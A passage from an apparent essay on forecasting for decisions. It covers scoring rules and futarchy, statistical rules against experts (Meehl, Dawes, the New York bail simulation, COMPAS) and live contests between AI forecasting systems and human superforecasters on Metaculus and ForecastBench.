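| Adviser's forecast for A | Agency always picks the higher forecast | Agency picks it 90% of the time | 90% of the time, score divided by chance of selection |
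|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (honest) | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 0% (false) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

With random selection alone, the adviser still does better by lying. Dividing her score by the probability of the option selected gives unlikely selections more weight, which exactly cancels her influence over which forecast the agency tests. Chen and colleagues prove that, in markets where several experts forecast in turn, no scoring rule can make an honest forecast uniquely best unless every option has some chance of selection.

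To keep the adviser honest, the agency must sometimes adopt a programme that it expects to fail. With a 10% chance of choosing B, its overall chance of success falls from 50% to 45.5%. Reducing the chance of B to 1% raises the chance of success to 49.55%, but the score for B must then be multiplied by 100. As the smallest chance approaches zero, the most that a decision-maker might have to pay its experts grows without limit. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small chances also make the experts' rewards vary widely. A public body must also stick to the draw, but an official who has just drawn the programme that everyone expects to fail will be under pressure to draw again. If the adviser expects a redraw, her old incentive returns.

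*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (2014), a later version of this work by Chen, Kash and colleagues, describes how to avoid the lottery by asking a single expert to recommend an action and aligning her incentives with the decision-maker's. For example, if she earns a fixed bonus whenever the chosen programme succeeds, she will recommend A. But according to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that when an expert's report determines the decision, the decision-maker can truthfully elicit only the expected value of the recommended action. The agency would get good advice but no trustworthy forecast for the option it turned down, so its officials could not easily apply different priorities of their own.

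### Futarchy

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a system of government in which people vote on goals and conditional betting markets determine policy. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. For each proposed policy, traders would bet on what that measure will be if the policy passes and, in a separate market, on what it will be if the policy fails. The policy would become law if the first market gave the higher estimate. Bets in the market for the outcome that did not occur would be refunded.

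Voters still set the target and traders supply the forecast, but no official has to approve the result once the market has closed. Much of the control then lies with those who define the measure of welfare and those who may put proposals to the market.

Critics object that someone with a stake in a policy could sway the decision by trading in the market. Suppose the market estimates welfare at 58 with a new bridge and 60 without it. A construction company could bet against welfare in the "without" market until that estimate fell to 57. The bridge would then go ahead and the company's bets would be void. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out more generally that trades in a void market have no financial effect on the trader, so manipulation can be free.

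Hanson argues that manipulation attracts its own correction. Anyone who pushes a price away from the truth is offering money to better-informed traders, and the prospect of this gives those traders a reason to do research. The argument is persuasive for an ordinary prediction market, where every bet is settled, but weaker for the bridge. The company does risk losing money, since its bets stand if the bridge is rejected. But a trader who buys at 57, believing the right figure is 60, profits only if enough others join her to stop the bridge. If they fall short, her bet is void along with the company's.

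Keeping an official in charge would provide a check on distorted prices, but the official may also distrust prices that are informative. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) ran an experiment in which managers could base decisions on market prices that other participants might have manipulated. The managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion of manipulation also led them to choose worse policies when nobody was manipulating the market. Futarchy avoids this loss because the price is binding, but this also means that nobody can disregard a manipulated price.

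MetaDAO, an organisation that runs on the Solana blockchain, decides on proposals using a version of futarchy in which the measure of welfare is the price of its own token. Traders buy and sell the token in two markets, one whose trades count only if the proposal passes and another whose trades count only if it fails. The proposal passes if the average price over the trading period is sufficiently higher in the first market. Averaging makes a brief last-minute attempt to move the price less effective. Even a long list of such decisions would be hard to evaluate, because nobody can observe what the token would have been worth if a decision had gone the other way.

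### Conditional and causal forecasts

Even if every trader is honest and well informed, futarchy's conditional markets estimate how things will go in the cases where a policy passes, while a decision-maker needs to know what difference passing it would make. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on AI forecasting systems, gives the example of two possible Democratic candidates for US president, Gavin Newsom and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. A forecaster might think that the party would nominate Ocasio-Cortez, a socialist, mainly during an economic crisis, when voters would probably turn against the Republicans anyway. The forecaster could then give her a 90% chance of winning if nominated and Newsom 50%, even if Newsom would be the stronger candidate in any given situation.

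To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Newsom would win 95% of the time in a crisis and 48% otherwise, while Ocasio-Cortez would win 92% of the time in a crisis and 40% otherwise. Newsom does better in both situations. But if there is a crisis in 96% of the cases where the party nominates her and 4% of those where it nominates him, the forecasts conditional on nomination are 90% for her and 50% for him. Both forecasts are accurate, but a party that followed them would choose the weaker candidate.

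The same thing can happen with any policy that governments tend to adopt in good times or bad. Hanson has suggested deciding a small share of cases at random, which would help because a random choice doesn't depend on the state of the economy. If the party chose its nominee at random one time in twenty, and bets counted only on those occasions, the conditional forecast would match the causal one. But traders would have their money tied up with no chance of profit the other nineteen times, so they would have little reason to correct small errors.

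AI systems already trade on prediction markets, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicts that cheap AI forecasters will greatly increase the number of informed bets on each question. More bets would make prices harder to distort, but they would not make a conditional forecast causal. The essay suggests asking an AI system for the causal forecast directly, and FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, added this feature after seeing a draft. A party official could then ask how each of two candidates would do if the party nominated them in the present economy. That is the right question, but after the election she could check the answer only for the candidate the party nominated.

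## Statistical rules against experts on past cases

Researchers can use past cases to check whether a statistical rule forecasts better than an expert. They give both the same information about each case, such as a student's test scores and grades, and compare the predictions with what happened. The new predictions cannot change these outcomes, although people's decisions at the time may have affected them.

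### Clinical and mechanical prediction

The psychologist Paul Meehl began this line of research with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. It compared clinical prediction, in which a person forms a judgment from the information, with statistical (or mechanical) prediction, in which a fixed procedure such as an equation combines it. Meehl reviewed the studies that had tried both and found that statistical prediction generally did at least as well. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) found no study in which clinical judgment did better when both methods used the same coded information.

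Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* covers 136 comparisons between clinicians and mechanical prediction. The mechanical method was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that the mechanical method was about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis.

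Nearly half of the comparisons were ties, but in practice a tie still favours the equation, because it is usually cheaper and gives the same answer to the same case every time. Replacing the clinicians would have made predictions much less accurate in only about 6% of these studies.

Meehl's own example of a fact an equation would leave out was a broken leg, which keeps a man at home on a night when the equation predicts he will go to the cinema. A comparison that gives the expert and the equation only the same coded information excludes such facts, so it can't measure the value of letting experts override the equation.

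### Why equal weights do well

According to Dawes, the equations succeed because experts are good at knowing what to look for but poor at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but an equation based on the features they recorded did predict survival.

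The equation's weights matter surprisingly little. The table shows the correlation between prediction and outcome in three of the studies that Dawes summarises. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Outcome | Human judges | Equation imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
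| First-year graduate grades (Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings (Oregon) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

An equation that imitates the judges does better than they do because it applies their policy consistently. But equations with random weights did about as well as that one or better, as long as each weight had the right sign, so the judges' weights added little beyond showing whether each factor raised or lowered the prediction.

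An equal-weight rule can predict almost as well as the best rule because the two can be highly correlated. Suppose two uncorrelated predictors, X and Y, each have a standard deviation of 1, and the best rule is X + 2Y. The equal-weight rule is X + Y. The covariance of the two rules is 3 and their standard deviations are √5 and √2, so their correlation is 3/√10, or about 0.95. If the best rule has a correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, the equal-weight rule has one of about 0.47. Estimating the weights from a small sample can easily lower the correlation by more than that. Dawes reports that fitted weights need at least 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal ones.

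The Oregon result is weaker evidence than it looks. The admissions committee's correlation of 0.19 comes from only 23 of the 111 students, and the committee had admitted all 23. Its ratings of this group had less room to vary than its ratings of all applicants, which tends to lower a correlation. The psychiatric study doesn't have this problem. Of its 29 clinical psychologists, 5 did better than equal weights and none did better than the fitted equation.

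### The New York bail simulation

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied the method to decisions about jail. After an arrest in New York City, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) explain in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that this decision depends on predicting whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on cases from 2008 to 2013, using only information that the judges had at the bail hearing. The model is a series of decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The researchers then simulated releasing defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest.

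In the simulation, this policy could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes where the gains came from. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Stricter judges jailed more people from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges also gave the current charge too much weight, so they often released high-risk defendants who faced a minor charge. A model trained to imitate the judges outperformed them, much as in Dawes's studies forty years earlier.

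### Outcomes that nobody observed

The records show whether a defendant missed court only if a judge released him. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the released defendants are not a random sample, which makes it hard to evaluate a model that would have released different people.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, so a model gives them all the same score. Sixty have a relative in the courtroom who promises to bring them back, which the judge can see but the file doesn't record. Six of those 60 would miss court if released, and so would 20 of the other 40. The judge releases the 60 and jails the 40. The records show that 10% of the released defendants missed court. A researcher who applies that rate to the jailed defendants would expect releasing them to add only 4 missed court dates, when it would add 20. The model looks better than the judge because the data leave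 out what the judge saw.

Kleinberg and colleagues could avoid part of this problem because the courts assigned cases to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others. The table illustrates the idea with invented numbers.

| Who decides on 1,000 similar defendants | Released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 900 | 120 |
| Stricter judges | 800 | 100 |
| Lenient judges, then the model jails 100 more | 800 | 80 |

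The researchers know how all 900 people released by the lenient judges behaved. If the model picks 100 of them to jail and 40 of those had missed court, the remaining 800 account for 80 missed court dates. The stricter judges also released 800 people, who account for 100 missed dates.

This comparison requires no guesses about jailed defendants, but it can only test a policy that jails more people than the lenient judges did. For the defendants whom even the lenient judges jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues had to run simulations under several assumptions about how much the judges had seen that was not in the files. The lenient judges had also already screened the other 900 defendants, so the comparison is better evidence for using a model after a lenient judge than for using one alone.

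### Later tests of the bail result

Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the New York data with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, he estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Using a model in place of the judges where they made such mistakes gave better results. Using it for all of their decisions gave mixed results, which depended on how much weight a policymaker gave to each kind of error. The data therefore support using a model for some decisions more strongly than for all of them.

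A good result for a researchers' model also doesn't show that the tools courts use are better than judges. Most of those tools are closer to a points table. One widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scores nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report a 2025 analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which found that the tool's recommendations misclassified defendants more often than judges working alone did, and would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it.

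The review also gives figures for six pretrial tools on a common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve. This is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the predicted outcome than to one who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5, and the tools ranged from 0.64 to 0.73.

Stevenson and Doleac's (2024) simulation of a sentencing tool in Virginia looks more favourable. Following the tool's recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but slightly increased reoffending. However, the simulation assumes that people in prison would, if released, reoffend at the same rate as released people with the same score, an assumption that failed in the example of the 100 defendants.

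### Untrained people against COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid asked 400 people online to make the same prediction from short descriptions of real defendants in Florida. The participants, who needed no legal training, were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. An equation with only two factors, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS.

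*Psychological AI* cites this work as evidence that COMPAS cannot predict more accurately than poorly paid online workers. That conclusion holds under the original experiment's conditions, which helped the participants. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly identical results, then found that algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when participants were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Algorithms also did better when the descriptions included more risk factors.

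Judges rarely get such quick feedback, and they get none about the people they jail. They also have to read police reports and victims' statements, where useful facts are mixed with irrelevant ones. Dressel and Farid's experiment is therefore weak evidence that judges can match a good algorithm, but stronger evidence that a commercial product may predict no better than a rule using two numbers anyone can look up.

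### The Fragile Families Challenge

Complex models may also have little advantage over simple ones in predicting outcomes further in the future. Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. They gave research teams thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. 160 teams submitted predictions of six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent lost a job.

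The organisers measured how much each model reduced the squared error compared with forecasting the average for everyone. The best entries reduced it by about 20% for school grades and material hardship, and by only about 5% for the other four outcomes. A benchmark equation with four predictors chosen by an expert in the field did almost as well as the best complex models.

In the training data, 6% of families had suffered an eviction. If the same share applied to the test families, a forecast of 6% for everyone would have a Brier score of 0.0564, and a 5% reduction would lower it to about 0.0536. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* (2025), which re-analyses the Challenge, warns that such percentage reductions are difficult to compare across outcomes because some are much rarer than others. This makes it harder to judge how much a complex model adds, but it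 doesn't change which model had the lower squared error on a given outcome.

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) used long interviews with 40 families to look for the causes of unpredictability, and concluded that these causes may apply broadly. Richer data may still help with some outcomes. *Large language models predict cognition and education* (2025) used childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958, and its predictions were close to or better than those from genetic data or expert assessment. The results may not carry over to today's pupils, according to the paper. School performance was also one of the more predictable outcomes in the Challenge, so success in predicting it would not imply success in predicting evictions.

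The Challenge did not compare the models with human forecasters, so it gives no reason to prefer a caseworker's judgment. But if a rule with four predictors does nearly as well as one with thousands, an agency can choose the simpler rule, which its own committee can read and change.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024) that limits like these undermine the whole class of systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. Institutions usually justify such systems as accurate, fair and efficient, but Wang and her colleagues contend that they tend to fail by those standards.

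Several of its objections concern the forecast. Social outcomes are hard to predict, and the people a system assesses may differ from those in its training data. If the system works worse for one group than another, adjusting the algorithm may not fix the underlying cause.

The paper also objects to basing decisions directly on forecasts. A forecast that a defendant will miss court doesn't show whether jail, a text-message reminder or a bus fare would be the best response. The outcome recorded in the data may also differ from the one the institution cares about. Courts want to prevent crime, but the data cover arrests, which depend partly on how many police officers an area has. People may change their behaviour to get a better score without changing the outcome the score is meant to predict. Giving people a fair chance to contest a decision requires explanations and staff time, which reduce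 the promised savings.

Defenders of statistical rules can reply that if a rule doesn't make the prediction, a person will. A bail judge also has to forecast an uncertain future from imperfect records, and her reasoning may be harder to inspect than an equation. When critics insisted that better experts would beat the equations, Dawes answered that they had had 25 years to produce such experts and had failed. He also quotes a dean who dismissed a rise in correlation from 0.2 to 0.4 by saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes responded that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown the rest to be predictable.

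This is a good reply on accuracy when the law requires a prediction about each person. It is much weaker on the choice of response, because a better forecast of missed court dates doesn't make jail the right way to prevent them. Some decisions also don't need individual forecasts. A legislature could require release for everyone charged with certain minor offences, or a university could hold a lottery among applicants with adequate grades. The case against predictive optimisation is therefore stronger when the institution wouldn't otherwise be predicting each person's future.

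### Fixed targets and simulated decisions

In tests on past cases, researchers choose the outcome to forecast in advance, so an expert who was pursuing a different goal can look like a bad forecaster. For example, a judge might release a high-risk defendant to let him keep his job, and the test would count the release as a mistake if he missed court. Kleinberg and colleagues found that their algorithm's gains remained after they accounted for concern about defendants' jobs or marriages, but they could not check every goal a judge might have.

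Choosing the goal can be the most contested part of a decision. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties and minority groups objected. According to Dawes, both sides argued about particular bullets, which mixed questions of policy with ballistics. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what mattered to them. They named three criteria, which were stopping an attacker from firing back, causing serious injury and endangering bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers suggested equal ones, and the city council accepted the bullet that scored best. Equal weights settled a disagreement about values in this case, while in Dawes's other examples they only approximated the best prediction.

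No judge in the bail simulation saw the model's scores. The computer released defendants in order of predicted risk, starting with the lowest. The results can support replacing a judge's forecast with the model's, at least for some defendants, but they don't show whether judges would follow it. They also don't settle how many people to jail. The same ranking could produce either fewer missed court dates or far fewer people in jail, depending on where someone sets the threshold for release.

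## Live forecasting contests between AI systems and people

Language-model forecasters compete with people on questions about the future, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. In the New York bail data, by contrast, the judges had made their decisions years before anyone compared them with a model. Both sides in a live contest can look up whatever they like. A bot that searches the news might even find the kind of unusual fact that a fixed formula leaves out, like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

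### How a language-model forecaster works

Most of these systems are general-purpose models such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a scaffold, a program that leads the model through a research process. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of one from FutureSearch, which was asked for the chance that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (separate runs of the model, each with its own task) and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it answered 7% and cited 212 sources. A system from a rival company, Preseen, answered 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%, depending on how she read an ambiguity in the question.

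The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) outlines the steps in a leading system from another company, Cassi AI:

1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. For the question about colds, one sub-question might be whether any vaccine could be on sale by 2035.
2. It retrieves current material and filters out whatever is irrelevant or old.
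3. Several language models each make a forecast.
4. Another model analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability.

The instructions for the third step can be simple. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs contests for bots, gives its own bots a prompt of about a page. Before giving a probability, the model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one way the answer could turn out to be no, and one way it could turn out to be yes. The prompt also includes a reminder that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly.

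Many developers run the whole process several times and take the median. If five runs give 5%, 6%, 7%, 9% and 40%, the average is 13.4% but the median is 7%, so one bad run has little effect. Most winners of Metaculus's bot contests also correct their forecasts for past overconfidence or underconfidence and set a minimum and maximum, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval*. *FutureEval* estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Winning bots used about 1.7 distinct sources of research on average, compared with 1.0 for the others. Wider research might improve forecasts, or more careful developers might just connect their bots to more sources.

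These contests use questions about the future because a language model could get the outcome of a past event from its training data or from a later article that its searches find. Researchers call this leakage. Developers can reduce it by choosing a model whose training ended before the event and giving it only pages from before then. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that start-ups do this to rerun old questions under different instructions, which people couldn't do without remembering the answers. But a single page that someone edited after the event can spoil such a test. With live questions, nobody knows the answers when the forecasts come in, but researchers have to wait for the outcomes and can never repeat the contest under the same conditions.

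### Metaculus's professionals against the best bots

The most careful comparison comes from FutureEval, a benchmark that Metaculus (2026) updates continuously. In its spring 2026 contest, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus chose a team of ten bots by their results on the other questions, so a bot could not earn a place through luck on the 99 used for the comparison. It then combined the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median.

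On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b/h),

where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the Pros gave 80% to something that happened, a bot team at 79% would score −1.3 and one at 65.5% would score −20. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average scores since 2024.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
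|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots showed no clear sign of catching up in the first four contests, and then the gap nearly disappeared. The p-value for summer 2026 is 0.935, so two equally good teams would differ by at least this much in about 94% of such contests, and Metaculus therefore detected no gap.

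This does not show that the teams are equal, because scores vary so much from question to question that a real difference could be hidden in them. The summer interval includes a 6.6-point lead for the Pros, which is the difference between giving 80% and 75% to something that happens. It also includes a lead of nearly the same size for the bots. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many questions.

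In spring, the Pros were more accurate on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin. The bots were behind on yes-or-no questions and ahead on numerical ones, although Metaculus warns against concluding much from this because there were only 21 numerical questions.

People did better in the individual rankings. Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the top four. But these rankings add up points, so they penalise bots that skip questions. One bot that answered only 71 of the 99 spring questions came fifteenth, though its average score would have put it fifth.

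The choice of bots mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 bots in the summer contest scored −12.08, far below the team of ten. An institution that picks a forecasting system with no track record, or averages every system on the market, should not expect the top team's accuracy.

### ForecastBench's claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its own benchmark. Half of the questions come from datasets, such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Cassi's system did best. The p-value for its difference from the superforecasters was 0.41, and those for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast.

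The superforecasters had not answered any of the questions that Cassi's system answered. The institute last collected their forecasts in July 2024, so it has to compare results on different questions, some harder than others. For market questions, it adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 questions where the market had 0.1003, so they beat it by 0.0173. It also reports that Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220 on a later set of questions.

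This comparison assumes that markets were as easy to beat in 2024 as in 2026. If markets have become more accurate since then, for example because AI systems now trade on them, the method favours the superforecasters. But superforecasters might do better today than in 2024 because they could use AI tools that did not exist then.

The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time and that the results fit parity better than a win for AI. It promised a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

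### Copying the market price

Another objection is that, for each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. That price reflects the judgment of a well-informed crowd, so a system could score well by repeating it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) points out that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the argument.

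ForecastBench reports accuracy on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the supplied market price unchanged would score 70.93 on market questions. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the market.

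Copying the market price doesn't explain the best results, however. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Even the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more recent than the one given in the question, would have scored only 72.26. The superforecasters had also seen the market price, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

Dominus ran 527 tests, enough to produce a few impressive results by chance, and after he corrected for this, none of the forecasters had demonstrably beaten the market. But other people had singled out Cassi's system and the superforecasters before his analysis, so he also tested each separately and got p-values of 0.004 and 0.017, respectively. The evidence that Cassi's system adds something to the market price is therefore reasonable but not conclusive.

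The distinction matters for an institution that wants to replace human forecasters, because a system that mostly adjusts a market price still depends on the people who trade in that market. Such a system may be much less useful for questions nobody is betting on, such as whether a local school will close.

### Good Judgment's other criticisms

Good Judgment also complains that the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas its own teams discuss questions and revise their answers. It cites earlier experiments in which teams consistently outperformed individuals. This criticism of what the benchmark measures is fair, but the human score was already the median of 39 people's forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 update made the opposite complaint, that comparing a single model with the median of a crowd was unfair.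 Cassi's use of several models partly addresses that complaint.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. One market question was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a system could largely answer from climate data. The company would prefer questions that decision-makers nominate, often about new situations with little data.

A Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions has been cited as evidence for human judgment. In the test, an AI system did about as well as the market but no better, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was for a time below 90%. The rate was cut, but a single decision is weak evidence that the superforecasters were better. A forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of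 0.0064, compared with zero for the superforecasters, who would have scored the worst possible 1 if they had been wrong.

Good Judgment noted in July that Metaculus's professionals had always led the bots by a large margin, but this was no longer true by the time Metaculus published its spring results in September.

### The Metaculus Cup and trading profits

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. On September 5, 2026, an AI system won it for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot. His bot beat systems from four start-ups that had raised more than 15 million dollars between them.

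One cup is weak evidence about who forecasts best in general. It has only about fifty questions and hundreds of entrants, so luck strongly affects who finishes first. Of the ten best human finishers in the spring cup, only two were in the top ten partway through the summer one. The human entrants are also not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such cups "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head competitions. He nevertheless changed his mind about AI forecasters in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), having written a year earlier that they could not compete with the best people.

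The format may also favour bots. Entrants earn more points the longer their forecasts stay close to the right answer, which helps anyone who can watch the news constantly and update their forecasts immediately. De Neufville describes Preseen's system reading election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files for one question and monitoring Vatican newsletters for another.

A model's rank depends on which people it is compared with. In the spring cup, a model with Metaculus's standard prompt ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, which put it in the top 3%. Most of the people it beat had skipped at least a quarter of the questions. Metaculus notes that the model also ranked 33rd among the 54 who had forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle.

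Trading results are more dramatic but harder to interpret. One of Preseen's founders turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio. Traders make money by finding prices that are wrong, and an AI system can search hundreds of markets a week, so it can make large profits without forecasting any given question better than a top human would. The founder did not expect to repeat his return, because his system had already made the easiest profits and others were competing for the rest. Traders whose bots lost money are also less likely to talk to journalists.

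### Cost and speed

A forecast from a team of superforecasters can cost more than 10,000 dollars and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. At 8 dollars each, an agency could buy 1,250 AI forecasts for 10,000 dollars. Such a large price difference may affect adoption more than any remaining difference in accuracy.

Most institutions never hire superforecasters, so their realistic alternative to an AI forecast is an official's guess or no explicit forecast at all. The river town would not pay 10,000 dollars to learn how likely a bridge repair is to finish before the rainy season, and a forecast that takes a week is useless when the river is already rising. An AI system slightly worse than a superforecaster could still be much better than what the town has now.

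Cheap forecasts also make it easier for decision-makers to ask follow-up questions. De Neufville argues that a single probability is hard to use, because decision-makers also want to know why the outcome is likely and what would change it. They might ask how the chance of finishing the bridge depends on the contractor, the weather or a second crew, and with a human team each question would add to the cost.

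The cost of checking forecasts has not fallen as much as the cost of producing them. An analyst who spent 15 minutes on each of 1,250 forecasts would need almost eight working weeks. An agency that buys forecasts in bulk will probably check only a few, which makes it less able to notice errors. A manager can also ask an AI system the same question in ten wordings and pass on the answer she likes best, which would be hard to do with a human team that charges 10,000 dollars each time.

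One of the founders of Preseen, a start-up, told The Straits Times that hedge funds have been the quickest to buy forecasts (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Another start-up, Mantic, supplies a large American company with scenarios for new regulation in its industry and has worked for the British government. A low price doesn't guarantee that buyers will follow the forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two systems about a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, which the writer's own movement was spending heavily to bring about. One system put the chance at 1% and the other at 2.2%. The writer stayed hopeful, reasoning that such an unusual question was probably outside what the systems were good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look".

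### Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two critics of predictive optimisation, have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams with simple automated tools. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that good human forecasters are already close to the best accuracy possible.

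The results so far are compatible with this, though neither FutureEval nor the cup consists only of geopolitical questions. The tie with a team of Pros could mean that both sides are near the limit, or that an improving system has caught up with people and not yet pulled ahead. The bots' rise from −20 to about zero within a year fits both explanations.

If the limit is close, it will be hard to tell who is right. Suppose each event in a set has a true chance of 70%. A perfect forecaster says 70% every time and has an expected Brier score of 0.21, the lowest possible. A forecaster who always says 65% has an expected score of 0.2125. That 0.0025 difference is tiny compared with the luck in each outcome. A contest would need about 1,300 independent questions before the expected difference was twice its standard error, and FutureEval's spring comparison had 99.

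The prediction also doesn't specify how large a difference counts as meaningful, which matters because a gap too small to show up in a contest can still reverse a decision when the forecast is close to the decision's threshold. People also increasingly use AI systems when they forecast. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, treats his company's system as another professional who helps him improve his forecasts. If most trained forecasters work that way, it will be hard to find a team that doesn't use AI to test the prediction against.

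Forecasts of when AI would catch up have varied widely. In 2025, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Cowen's estimate looks much closer so far. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Several superforecasters added that this would not mean much, partly because so many systems take the test that one would eventually pass by chance. Metaculus projected that AI would pass its Pros by mid-2027. Its users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer cup.

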